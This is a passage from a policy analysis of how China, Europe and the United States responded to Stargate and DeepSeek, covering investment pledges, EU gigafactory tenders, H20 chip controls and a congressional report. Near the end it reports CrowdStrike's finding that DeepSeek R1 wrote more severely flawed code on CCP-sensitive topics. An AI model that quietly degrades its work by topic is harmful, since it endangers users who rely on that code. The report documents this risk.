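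Ding Xuexiang's remarks on AI at Davos came too early to be a reply to Trump. China's foreign ministry posted the speech he gave before taking the question, *Keeping to the Right Path of Multilateralism* (Ding, 2025), at 22:02 Beijing time. That was just after nine in the morning in Washington, and the White House event took place in the afternoon. The consultancy Trivium China also treated the remarks as a restatement of existing positions (*Ding Xuexiang reiterates China's AI positions at Davos*, 2025).

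At the foreign ministry's briefing on 22 January, the day after Larry Ellison stood beside Trump to launch Stargate, journalists asked about tariffs, the Panama Canal and whether Ellison might buy TikTok. The transcript, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on January 22, 2025* (2025), contains no question or comment about Stargate itself. Neither does the transcript for 24 January, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spokesperson Mao Ning of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2025). Officials may have commented elsewhere, but the ministry apparently did not feel it had to denounce Stargate.

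The Chinese government had reacted very differently a week earlier to a new American rule on AI chips. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule would have capped the number of chips that most countries could buy and kept the block on sales to China. On 14 January a foreign ministry spokesman accused the United States of abusing export controls "to maliciously suppress China" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025*, 2025). The commerce ministry also responded. The contrast suggests that Beijing cared more about losing access to chips than about American companies building data centers, but it doesn't prove this, because governments routinely protest against sanctions and rarely against another country's investments, even ones that worry them.

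Chinese state media covered Stargate with some skepticism. *松绑人工智能监管,面临多个现实挑战,特朗普公布5000亿美元AI投资计划* (Ni, 2025), an article in the Chinese-language edition of the Global Times, which the Communist Party controls, collected doubts from American news organizations. Bloomberg had asked where SoftBank would find the money, since it held only 3.8 trillion yen (roughly $25 billion) in cash and equivalents. CNN had pointed to a Wisconsin factory that Trump and the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn announced in 2017. Foxconn promised $10 billion and 13,000 jobs, then cut its plans to $672 million and fewer than 1,500 jobs. Ni also noted that OpenAI and Microsoft had been planning a data center called Stargate in early 2024. The article would have given readers little reason to think that China urgently needed a matching plan.

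### The Politburo session of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top body of about two dozen officials, held a study session on AI. At these sessions, an expert lectures the leadership and then Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, gives a speech. The only previous session on AI was in 2018. State media published a summary, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated into English as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

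Xi asked the country to be self-reliant in AI and to focus on applying it. He wanted researchers to master advanced chips and basic software so that China would have a complete system under its own control. He called for national planning of computing infrastructure and more data sharing, and said officials should use tools including taxes, government purchasing and education. He described the risks of AI as "unprecedented" and asked for new laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans. He promised to help poorer countries develop their own AI capabilities. The summary does not mention Stargate or the United States.

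In Webster and Loke's *Forum*, on the website DigiChina, several of the specialists saw little change in policy. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded that even DeepSeek's success had not altered Beijing's strategy of relying on companies for breakthroughs and on the state for support. In her view, Chinese leaders thought they could win the competition with the United States by spreading AI through the economy. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how closely the message matched earlier ones, and by its omission of large language models, the technology behind DeepSeek and ChatGPT. The invited lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was known for his work in computer vision. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou, who study Chinese AI safety policy, thought Xi had stated existing safety priorities more forcefully without changing their direction.

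Paul Triolo, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, interpreted the session differently, calling Xi's demand for domestic chips and software a direct response to the danger of falling behind and to American policies such as the AI diffusion rule. He also thought Chinese leaders increasingly believed the United States meant to race to human-level AI and use it to gain a decisive advantage over China. Stargate could well have strengthened that belief, but neither Triolo nor the other contributors mentioned it.

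The April session was probably planned well in advance. An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk explains that party officials choose the lecturer, work on the text with him and may hold three dress rehearsals. One professor said his 2013 lecture took more than three months to prepare. Planning for the April session may have begun in January, and the contributor considers DeepSeek the obvious reason. DeepSeek released R1 one day before Stargate was announced, so the timing fits either explanation. DeepSeek is the better explanation because it had caught the attention of the party's leaders by April, and there is no comparable sign that Stargate had.

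The contributor adds that such sessions usually spread a leader's settled views and seldom introduce new policy. The April meeting is therefore good evidence of what Xi wanted but poor evidence that he had just changed his mind. It came about two and a half years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the 2018 session followed the 2016 victory of Google's AlphaGo over a Go champion by a similar interval. The contributor allows that this may be a coincidence. If it is not, the leadership takes years to absorb a demonstration of what AI can do, and is even less likely to have answered Stargate within five days.

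### How much of Stargate existed by late 2026

Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, was probably complete by November 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that its eight buildings held 824 megawatts of computing equipment, with a capital cost of $31.2 billion. Oracle confirmed in September that it had delivered six of the buildings, and Epoch AI estimated when the last two would be finished from the pace of earlier construction. The 1.2 gigawatts planned for the site also includes power for cooling and other uses.

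In April 2026, only one of Stargate's seven American sites, Abilene, was running, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Together the seven sites have more than nine gigawatts of planned power. Construction of the other six began between mid-2025 and early 2026, after Stargate was announced. The second Texas site, in Shackelford County, is expected to cost about $53 billion eventually, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects that its first building will start operating no earlier than August 2027. Texas approved a 2.6-gigawatt gas power plant for the site only in November 2026, according to *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026). The New Mexico site was also still under construction in September, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*.

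Almost half of the four years had passed by then, and the equipment at Abilene accounted for about 6 percent of the $500 billion. That share understates the spending because it leaves out money spent on unfinished sites. The total raised so far is hard to establish, partly because it is unclear what belongs to Stargate. According to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*, the early sites were apparently being built without SoftBank and outside the joint venture that Trump presented, even though OpenAI called them Stargate sites.

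In August 2026, the partners were still expanding their plans and securing money for them one phase at a time. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reported a lease for a site larger than the seven earlier sites combined. *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026), apparently about the same project, gave its size as 8 gigawatts and reported that Nvidia had invested $1.5 billion in SB Energy and agreed to a financial guarantee. This backing covered a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts.

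Plans also changed after work had begun. OpenAI dropped an expansion of Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, and Microsoft took over the neighboring 900-megawatt project. Residents opposed the site in Michigan, and the town of Lordstown, Ohio, banned future data centers. Abilene's third and fourth buildings were due in March 2026 but were still not online in June, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. (Epoch AI's estimate is a little earlier, in late May.) A foreign government that ranked American projects by publicity would have underrated Amazon's data center for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, which had passed one gigawatt in March, about five times what Abilene had running at the time.

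The announcement gave other governments some useful information. Construction followed at six new sites, and the comparison with Foxconn now looks weak because Abilene alone has received about three times the investment Foxconn originally promised. But the announcement was a poor guide to how much computing power would exist in any given year, and even people watching the sites made errors. In April 2026 Epoch AI counted four working buildings at Abilene, then cut the number to two after Oracle disclosed how much power was in use.

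Because Stargate's construction was slow and visible, China's leaders did not have to decide in January 2025 whether the $500 billion was real. They could wait and see which buildings went up, so their lack of an immediate response doesn't show that they thought Stargate unimportant.

### Imitation, industrial policy or a reaction to chip controls

The argument that China imitated Stargate in early 2025 rests on the timing of the Bank of China's plan. Of the other two sources of money, the AI fund came too early to be a response, and the guidance fund covered too much besides AI. But the bank's plan resembles its promises to other industries, and a large state bank is unlikely to have drawn up a five-year program in less than a week. The bank may have hurried out a finished plan because Stargate was in the news, which would explain the date of the announcement but not the decision to provide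 the money.

American export controls are a more likely cause than Stargate. Global Times' *China sets up 60 billion yuan investment fund to accelerate AI innovations* (2025) reported the AI fund on 20 January and described the new chip rule as part of an American campaign against Chinese AI. Cao noted that the fund was created days after Washington tightened its controls. But, as with the bank's plan, officials could hardly have organized an $8.2 billion fund in a few days. The earlier controls, which began in October 2022, are more plausible as a cause. They had been in force for 19 months when the government set up the third phase of the Big Fund, which later supplied capital to the AI fund. Xi's emphasis on chips and software in April 2025 also fits this explanation, since China depends on foreign suppliers for both.

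Yet China's AI ambitions predate the controls. The government published a national AI plan in 2017, with targets for 2030, and the Politburo held its first session on AI a year later. Kevin Neville, another contributor to Webster and Loke's forum, found that Xi's remarks in 2025 echoed the 2017 plan's goals with more urgency. Most likely, China was carrying out a long-standing industrial policy and the controls made domestic chips a more pressing part of it. Schram's models suggest that a state will adjust in this way when a rival tries to slow it. China's treatment of Nvidia's chips when it had a chance to buy them is a better test of how far the controls drove its policy.

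China had been trying to catch up with American AI for years, and in that broader sense it was imitating the United States, but it did not adopt Stargate's approach as its national plan. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an "AI Plus" plan that set targets for the use of AI. The targets were more than 70 percent adoption of new AI applications by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. They fit Loke's view that Beijing hoped to win by putting AI to use. Chinese companies and local governments were also building data centers, and would plan much larger ones, but they had started before Trump announced the $500 billion Stargate project.

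## Europe's response to Stargate

Chinese leaders hardly mentioned Stargate, but company founders in Europe demanded an equivalent within a day of its announcement. On 9 February 2025, less than three weeks after the White House event, President Emmanuel Macron said France had its own equivalent. Two days later, the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU), presented a plan to raise €200 billion for AI.

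Nobody in Europe seems to have tried to slow Stargate down. Some European regulators were restricting DeepSeek's chatbot at the time, but Stargate was an ally's project. Europe therefore either imitated it or announced things it would have done anyway.

### Calls for a European Stargate

The first demands for a European response came from people who build or finance AI companies, all of whom stood to gain from more spending on AI in Europe. Verena Pausder, who chairs the German Startup Association, called Stargate a wake-up call, as Partington and Coulter reported in *‘This must be a wake-up call for Europe’* (2025). Jan Marquardt, who heads a Hamburg software company, warned that Europeans were making themselves "completely dependent on others". An investor at Lightspeed, a venture capital firm with a stake in the French AI developer Mistral, suggested that France could free up about $10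 billion by no longer raising pensions in line with inflation. The chief executive of SAP, Germany's largest software company, also wanted a European response, according to The Next Web's *Trump AI plan exposes threat of Europe ‘surrendering’ to big tech* (2025).

*Stargate and the fight for AI supremacy* (2025), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, told Europe to "go big or go home". CEPS acknowledged doubts about Stargate's funding but thought Trump's political backing mattered more. It wanted the EU to concentrate public money on a few large investments and reform pension funds so that more savings would go into technology. By CEPS's count, the EU had set aside only €2.1 billion for "AI factories", centers attached to public supercomputers where companies and researchers can get computing power.

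The Commission reacted mildly. On 22 January it pointed to its "extensive cooperation" with the United States and said it would continue its own initiatives, including an AI strategy already in preparation, according to Stieffatre in *EU struggles to compete with Donald Trump’s massive AI project Stargate*. It did not publicly mention any plan to match Stargate.

### What was in the French €109 billion

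French President Emmanuel Macron went on television to announce €109 billion ($112 billion) of AI investment, which he called "the equivalent for France of what the United States announced with Stargate", as Piquard reported in *IA : avec l'annonce de « 109 milliards d'euros d'investissements » privés* (2025). The next day he opened an international AI summit in Paris, where he compared the sum with "some big recent announcements made in the US" and said it was on the right scale for a market of France's size. He was right relative to population, since France has about a fifth of America's inhabitants and $112 billion is a little over a fifth of Stargate's $500 billion.

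The comparison works less well once the total is taken apart. These were some of the larger pledges, from Piquard's article and a list that Stargardter compiled for Reuters:

| Investor | Home country | Pledge | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emirati investors, including MGX | United Arab Emirates | €30–50 billion | A data center campus, location undecided |
| Brookfield | Canada | €20 billion by 2030 | Mostly data centers, including a very large one in Cambrai |
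| Fluidstack | Britain | €10 billion in a first phase | A supercomputer, due to operate in 2026 |
| Digital Realty | United States | Up to €6 billion | Data centers around Paris and in Marseille |
| Amazon | United States | €6 billion by 2031 | Cloud infrastructure |
| Iliad | France | €3 billion | Mostly its own data centers |
| Mistral | France | "Several billion" euros | Its first data center, south of Paris |

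Most of this money was to come from abroad. The Emirati and Canadian pledges alone made up between 46 and 64 percent of the €109 billion, depending on how much the Emiratis spent. Macron gave the total to the nearest billion, but it was less precise than that because the Emirati pledge could vary by €20 billion. The French "equivalent" of Stargate also relied partly on MGX, which had invested in Stargate itself.

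Amazon had already announced more than €1.2 billion of its share in May 2024, eight months before Stargate. Fluidstack had only signed a memorandum of understanding with the French government, a statement of intent that is rarely binding.

Macron described the whole sum as private investment. The public investment bank Bpifrance promised another €10 billion for AI companies by 2029, which Piquard listed alongside the private pledges without making clear whether Macron had counted it. The French state's own spending has been far smaller than the announced total. A French Sénat report puts the cost of the national AI strategy at €2.4 billion over three phases.

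The French government mainly helped by making it easier to build. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), the text of his summit speech, Macron offered investors 35 sites that officials had already identified, faster permits and plenty of low-carbon electricity. France had exported 90 terawatt-hours of electricity the year before. He told investors to "plug, baby, plug", a response to Trump's slogan about drilling for oil. Spare nuclear power would have attracted data center builders without Stargate, but they might not all have come forward in the same week.

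### InvestAI and the gigafactories

On 11 February the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced InvestAI at the summit, a plan to "mobilise" €200 billion. The European AI Champions Initiative, a group of companies and investors, pledged three-quarters of this. Latitude Media (2025) reported that the pledge covered five years, that the venture capital firm General Catalyst led the group, and that its supporters included SAP, Siemens and Mistral. Since the French announcement also included Mistral's plans, adding its €109 billion to the €200 billion could count some projects twice.

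Von der Leyen called the remaining €50 billion a "top up", but it was not new public money. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) explains that the first funds would come from existing EU programs for research, digital technology and investment. National governments could add money they already received from the EU for regional development. The EU budget would take on part of the risk to make other investors more willing to join.

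The most concrete part was a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", data centers for training the largest AI models. Each would have about 100,000 advanced chips, roughly four times as many as each of the AI factories then being set up.

Latitude Media thought InvestAI echoed Stargate's structure. In both plans, a politician announced a very large round sum, most of which others would provide. But Stargate was a company that would build data centers mainly for OpenAI, while the Commission wanted to share compute among researchers and businesses. Von der Leyen's model was CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that many European countries fund together. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), she did not name Stargate, but she rejected the idea that Europe should "replicate what others are doing and run after their strengths", and said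 it should concentrate on using AI in industry.

These totals depend heavily on what officials choose to count. In her speech, she said that the EU was investing €10 billion in AI factories, nearly five times the figure CEPS had given two weeks earlier, but the Commission's number includes money from national governments.

### How much would have happened anyway

Britain's government published an AI Opportunities Action Plan earlier in January, before Trump announced Stargate, so at least one large European country had decided to pursue AI investment without Stargate's prompting. Chatham House valued the plan at $14 billion and thought it might take years, if not decades, to attract enough investment. Britain's example doesn't show why France or the Commission acted, but it makes their plans less surprising.

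The French and EU efforts had started before Stargate. *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, 2025) dates the French government's AI strategy to 2018. The Commission proposed AI factories in January 2024 and had chosen the first seven by that December. The Paris summit was also planned before Stargate, since gathering several dozen heads of state and government takes more than three weeks.

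The summit explains the timing of the €109 billion better than Stargate does. Hosts want good news to announce, and companies can please them by saving an investment for the occasion or announcing it a second time. France gathers such pledges every year at Choose France, a meeting for foreign investors where Amazon made its earlier promise.

Stargate probably changed how Macron presented the money. Without it, he would have had no American total to compare with his own, and less reason to add so many separate projects together. Stargate may also have led companies to pledge more, but the individual pledges contain no evidence of this.

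The gigafactories are more likely to have been a reaction to Stargate, because they were much larger than what the EU was already building. But models were growing quickly in 2024, so EU officials could have planned larger successors to the AI factories even without Trump's announcement.

DeepSeek released R1 before Stargate was announced, but French politicians soon gave the opposite order. A foreign affairs committee record from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, begins with Stargate, describes DeepSeek's model as the Chinese "riposte" a week later, and presents France's billions in AI investment as proof that Europe was keeping up.

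### What Europe had built by late 2026

By early December 2026, almost 22 months after the summit, the EU had not yet chosen who would build the gigafactories. Construction was to begin in 2027.

Interest had seemed very strong at first. In December 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that companies had expressed interest in projects worth more than €230 billion, according to Awesome Capital's *EU to open call for AI gigafactories in early 2026* (2025). She expected formal bidding to open in early 2026, but it opened on 30 July. By then the plan had grown from four gigafactories to as many as seven, and from €20 billion to about €30 billion.

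A group of companies, investors and public bodies would build and run each AI gigafactory. The EU does not intend to own the sites, but it and national governments would buy some of their computing time. *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), from EuroHPC JU, the European body in charge of public supercomputers, describes this public money as an "anchor customer". Having a large, reliable buyer makes it easier for a builder to borrow and reduces its risk if the market is weak.

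The public share is supposed to be about €10 billion, with at least €20 billion more from private investors. But only about €1 billion had been committed when bidding opened, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026). Most of the public money is to come from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

Bids for the EU's AI gigafactories were originally due on 12 November 2026. In October the EU moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no offers, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The later delays are more revealing than the lack of offers three weeks before the deadline, because bidders for large contracts often wait until the end. The EU had divided the contracts into two lots. In November it moved the deadline for the first to 4 February 2027 because some governments had not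 finished approving their share of the money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). It then extended the deadline for the second to 30 December to give bidders more time, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). Spain's group, which includes its government, the bank Santander and the telephone company Telefónica, is competing in the second lot.

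Before the latest delays, the European Commission wanted the seven planned AI gigafactories to be running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Stargate's Abilene site probably took about two and a half years to build. Its estimated cost of $31.2 billion is close to the roughly $34 billion the EU hopes to raise for all seven gigafactories.

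The French sites are harder to judge as a group. At Choose France in June 2026, Macron (2026) said that recent editions of the event had brought in €87 billion of foreign investment and more than 50,000 jobs. Those figures cover every industry (one of his examples was the appliance maker Vorwerk), so they don't show how much of the €109 billion has turned into working data centers.

### Dependence, jobs and prestige

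Sagan's security motive, in its usual form, explains little of Europe's response, because the Europeans who wanted to match Stargate did not fear that America would use its data centers against them.

European leaders worried about depending on foreign AI. Macron told CNN before the Paris AI summit that Europe was "not in the race" and might become merely a consumer of AI, with no control over its development, as Ataman and Quest reported in *Europe ‘not in the AI race today,’ French President Macron says*. This fear predated Stargate, as the European Commission had made reducing Europe's technological dependence an explicit aim in February 2020.

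*Searching for European Alternatives* (Sarkar, 2026) examines 22 cases in which European public bodies decided to replace standard software, usually from large American companies. Digital sovereignty was a reason in only one of the 15 cases before 2020, but in six of the seven since then. The cases are not a representative sample, and four of those six date from 2025, when relations with Washington were already worse. Still, they suggest that Stargate intensified an existing worry about digital sovereignty.

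Jobs and prestige mattered too. An answer in the Assemblée nationale defending the €109 billion listed employment, sovereignty and independence among its benefits. Macron called the total "a great message of pride" and declared France "back in the race". Von der Leyen promised the largest public-private partnership in the world for trustworthy AI. Prestige would explain why both leaders emphasized totals, which are a poor guide to how much compute a European company will be able to use. Piquard pointed out that the French total was hard to reconcile with another of the summit's themes, AI that uses fewer resources.

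There is a good argument that dependence is itself a matter of security, because a government can coerce an ally by withholding something the ally can't replace. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule had exempted only ten of the EU's 27 members from its chip limits. By July 2026 European leaders were worried that others could "weaponise" their reliance on foreign technology, according to *EU offers 10 billion euros for seven AI gigafactories* (2026), and Virkkunen called access to large amounts of compute "a strategic necessity". On this view, Europe resembles a country under an ally's nuclear protection. France built its own bomb partly because it doubted America would always provide that protection.

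I don't think this argument can be dismissed, but the plans only partly fit it. The gigafactories will still use American chips. As part of a trade deal with Washington, the Commission signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure the supply. A European-run data center in Europe would offer some protection, since Washington could stop selling new chips more easily than it could disable installed ones, but that protection would wear off as the chips aged. France relies on Emirati and Canadian investors, which spreads its dependence among more countries but doesn't end it. A government that mainly feared being cut off would presumably have committed more of its own money and done so sooner.

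Economists at ZEW, a research institute in Mannheim, doubted that Europe should try to match Stargate. In ZEW's *Stargate Is No Reason to Bury Our Heads in the Sand*, Irene Bertschek considers it "almost impossible" to catch up with the United States. She recommends focusing on fields where Europe could have an advantage, such as AI for manufacturing and medicine, and making the data in those fields easier to use. But she also wants more European infrastructure for the sake of independence.

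Her two recommendations are compatible because independence takes less compute than parity. Europe would need enough to keep its hospitals, factories and public services running and to train the models they use, regardless of how much the United States was building. Macron scaled the American total to the size of France, whereas a plan for independence would start by estimating how much compute those uses require.

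## Washington's response to DeepSeek

Unlike European governments, which were reacting to an ally's data centers, the United States was reacting to a rival's success. It had a way to slow that rival, because an American company, Nvidia, designed the chips on which DeepSeek trained R1. On 15 April 2025, twelve weeks after R1's release, Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a license to sell China the H20, the most advanced AI chip it could still legally export there. American officials had discussed restricting the H20 for months before R1 came out, so the timing doesn't show that R1 prompted the rule.

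### Trump's "wake-up call"

On 27 January, the day Nvidia's shares plunged, President Trump told Republican members of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek's release should be "a wake-up call for our industries", according to the official transcript on GovInfo. The phrase made headlines, but Trump sounded more pleased than alarmed. He called cheaper AI "a positive" because American companies could use the same methods and spend less, and he said nobody really knew whether DeepSeek's claims were true. He wanted American companies to compete harder, and did not mention export controls when he discussed DeepSeek.

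In the same speech, Trump threatened tariffs of up to 100 percent on foreign-made chips. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, saw a "clear tension" between such tariffs and the drive to build data centers, because American builders would have to pay much more for chips made in Taiwan (quoted in Meyer, 2025, *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*).

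David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI, argued that R1 proved Trump right to have revoked President Biden's AI safety rules a week earlier. Sacks said the rules had held American companies back while Chinese companies faced no similar restrictions. Meyer pointed out that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules of its own.

### Bills in Congress and bans on government devices

Members of Congress proposed laws within days. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the broadest on 29 January, and his office presented it as a response to DeepSeek. The bill would ban AI technology imports from China and exports to it, joint research with Chinese companies, and American investment in Chinese AI, according to his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the bill as proposed but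 not enacted in its entry *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025).

A narrower bill attracted more support. On 6 February Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, introduced a bill to ban DeepSeek's app on federal devices, similar to the existing TikTok ban (Brown, *House lawmakers propose DeepSeek ban on U.S. government devices*, 2025). The bill has sponsors from both parties (U.S. House of Representatives, *H.R. 1121*, 2025) but is still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025). In March the White House was considering its own ban on government employees using R1, according to SiliconANGLE's *China's DeepSeek labeled national security threat in bipartisan House committee report* (2025).

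Some states moved faster, including Texas, which banned DeepSeek from state-owned devices on 31 January. LegiPlex's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025) lists a Kansas bill that covers DeepSeek, other AI platforms controlled by a "country of concern", and certain Chinese-made DNA sequencers.

Hawley's bill is a clear case of denial because it would withhold money and know-how from Chinese developers. Banning an app from government phones instead protects the information officials might type into it, but would hardly slow DeepSeek, which does not depend on those officials for customers. A device ban also has more to do with who runs a service than with how good its model is. TikTok had already been banned from government devices, though it was not seen as changing the balance of power.

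### The license requirement for the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just within American limits, which mainly restricted how fast a chip could calculate. It reduced the chip's calculating speed but kept its fast connections to memory and to other chips. This made the H20 better suited to running models than to training them. Training depends heavily on calculating speed, while running a finished model depends more on fast access to memory, because the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each new token.

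R1 made the H20 more valuable because a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. In February 2025, Chinese companies including Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were ordering more H20s to meet demand for DeepSeek's models, according to Nellis and Freifeld in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

By 30 January Trump's officials were discussing restrictions on sales of the Nvidia chip to China, though Bloomberg's *Trump officials discuss tighter curbs on Nvidia's China sales* said the talks were at a very early stage. Arab News' *Trump officials discussing tightening curbs on Nvidia's China sales, sources say* traced the idea to the Biden administration. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, said that high-level officials had been discussing it for more than half a year and that "DeepSeek highlights it."

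The pressure grew in February, when Hawley and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren jointly called for controls on the H20. Fortune reported that the administration was also asking Japan and the Netherlands to stop their engineers from maintaining chipmaking equipment in China, a restriction Biden had wanted too.

The H20 rule was ready by early April, but Feng and Allyn (2025) reported on 9 April, in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, that the White House had put it on hold after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Trump's Florida club. One of their two anonymous sources said Nvidia had promised new investments in American data centers. Feng and Allyn could not establish whether Huang had spoken to Trump at the dinner.

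That same day, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, according to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors. On 14 April, the government told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia announced plans that day to build up to $500 billion worth of AI servers in the United States over four years. If Nvidia was offering this investment in exchange for permission to sell, the offer seems to have delayed the requirement by a few days at most.

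Officials did not publicly give DeepSeek as the reason for restricting H20 sales to China. According to Nvidia's filing, the government was concerned that Chinese buyers could use the chips in a supercomputer, and the Commerce Department cited only "national and economic security". These explanations may reflect the rule's legal basis more than its motive, because the United States had restricted chips for Chinese supercomputers since 2022 and officials could fit the H20 into that category. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, did connect DeepSeek to the 2022 restrictions, arguing on the day of Nvidia's disclosure that the machine DeepSeek used to train V3 had probably broken them.

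Officials had the idea of restricting the H20 before DeepSeek, but DeepSeek probably made the restriction more urgent and gave senators a simple way to explain it. Its effect on the date is harder to judge, because the bureau that writes export rules had lost senior staff in February, which slowed its work, and by April the United States was in a trade war with China. Feng and Allyn's sources had expected tight H20 controls to be part of that trade war. An H20 rule would probably have come at some point in 2025 even without DeepSeek.

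### What the rule cost and what it stopped

Nvidia first expected a charge of up to about $5.5 billion for H20 inventory and orders it could no longer use, but in May it told investors that the actual charge was $4.5 billion (Nvidia, 2025). It could not ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next one, or some 15 percent of the revenue it would otherwise have forecast.

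Losses on this scale suggest that officials took Chinese access to the chips seriously, but in July 2025 Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume.

Chinese companies had expected the rule. They bought $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of 2025 to build up stocks, according to a report in The Information that Feng and Allyn cited. Most of those purchases must have been orders not yet delivered, because Nvidia recorded only $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter ending 27 April. Adding the $2.5 billion it could not ship and the $8 billion it expected to lose gives $15.1 billion, close to the reported total. Chinese buyers therefore received roughly less than a third of what they had ordered. The months of public discussion gave them time to react, as Schram's models predict, but they could not get most of the chips in time.

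### The Select Committee's report

The House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates competition with the Chinese Communist Party, published its report on DeepSeek on 16 April, a day after Nvidia's disclosure. That was too late to have caused the H20 rule, though the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, had both sponsored the device ban in February. The executive summary of the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) calls DeepSeek "a profound threat" to national security and lists four findings:

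- DeepSeek's app sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government classes as a Chinese military company.
- DeepSeek shapes the model's answers to fit party propaganda, as Chinese law requires.
- DeepSeek "highly likely" used unlawful distillation of American models.
- DeepSeek appears to use Nvidia chips, reportedly including tens of thousands that the United States restricts.

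The first two findings matter for anyone using the DeepSeek app, and they support banning it from government devices, but they have little to do with how capable DeepSeek is. The data finding doesn't apply to a copy of R1 running on an American computer, because that copy doesn't need to contact DeepSeek's servers.

The last two are relevant to whether the United States could have slowed DeepSeek down, and the committee worded both cautiously. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the committee's figure of at least 60,000 Nvidia processors came from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The figure doesn't show how many of them DeepSeek obtained illegally. Buyers could legally import H800s until October 2023 and H20s until April 2025, so DeepSeek may have legally bought chips that were restricted by the time of the report. To prove smuggling, investigators would need to know when and through whom DeepSeek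 got each batch.

Trump's officials had already begun investigating in January whether DeepSeek had bought banned chips through intermediaries in Singapore, according to Fortune (2025). The committee asked Nvidia about its customers in 11 Asian countries. Sales figures alone can't show where the chips went, because the billing location often differs from the destination. Nvidia billed customers in Singapore $10.1 billion in one quarter of 2025 but told investors that it almost always shipped those products elsewhere. It added that US-based customers accounted for 99 percent of the Singapore revenue from export-controlled data center products, Fortune reported.

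The report is more convincing as a correction to the story that a small start-up had beaten Silicon Valley on a small budget. High-Flyer, the Chinese trading firm run by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had put at least $420 million into DeepSeek and shared a supercomputer containing 10,000 Nvidia chips, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop.

The House Select Committee on the CCP recommended wider export controls, better enforcement and action on the risks from Chinese models. To improve enforcement, it proposed whistleblower rewards and more funding (Huot-Marchand, 2025, *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*). The committee's announcement of the report, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), said the administration was already working to close the H20 loophole.

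Moolenaar later obtained Nvidia's internal records. In a January 2026 letter to the commerce secretary (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), he wrote that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek get more out of its H800s by fitting its algorithms and software to the chips. Nvidia's staff had boasted internally about how few chip hours V3 needed. At the time, nothing in the public record marked DeepSeek as a military supplier, and Nvidia treated it as an ordinary customer. The chip controls limited hardware but did not cover engineering help. If Moolenaar's account is right, part of the efficiency that seemed to defeat the controls came from the American company they were supposed to restrain.

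The letter also describes a possible danger in R1's downloadable version. The security company CrowdStrike ran the model on its own computer and found that it was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when prompts touched on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. CrowdStrike could not determine why. Moolenaar asked the Commerce Department to propose rules on using Chinese models in the United States. Such rules would go much further than banning an app from government phones.

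### Did DeepSeek prove that export controls had failed?

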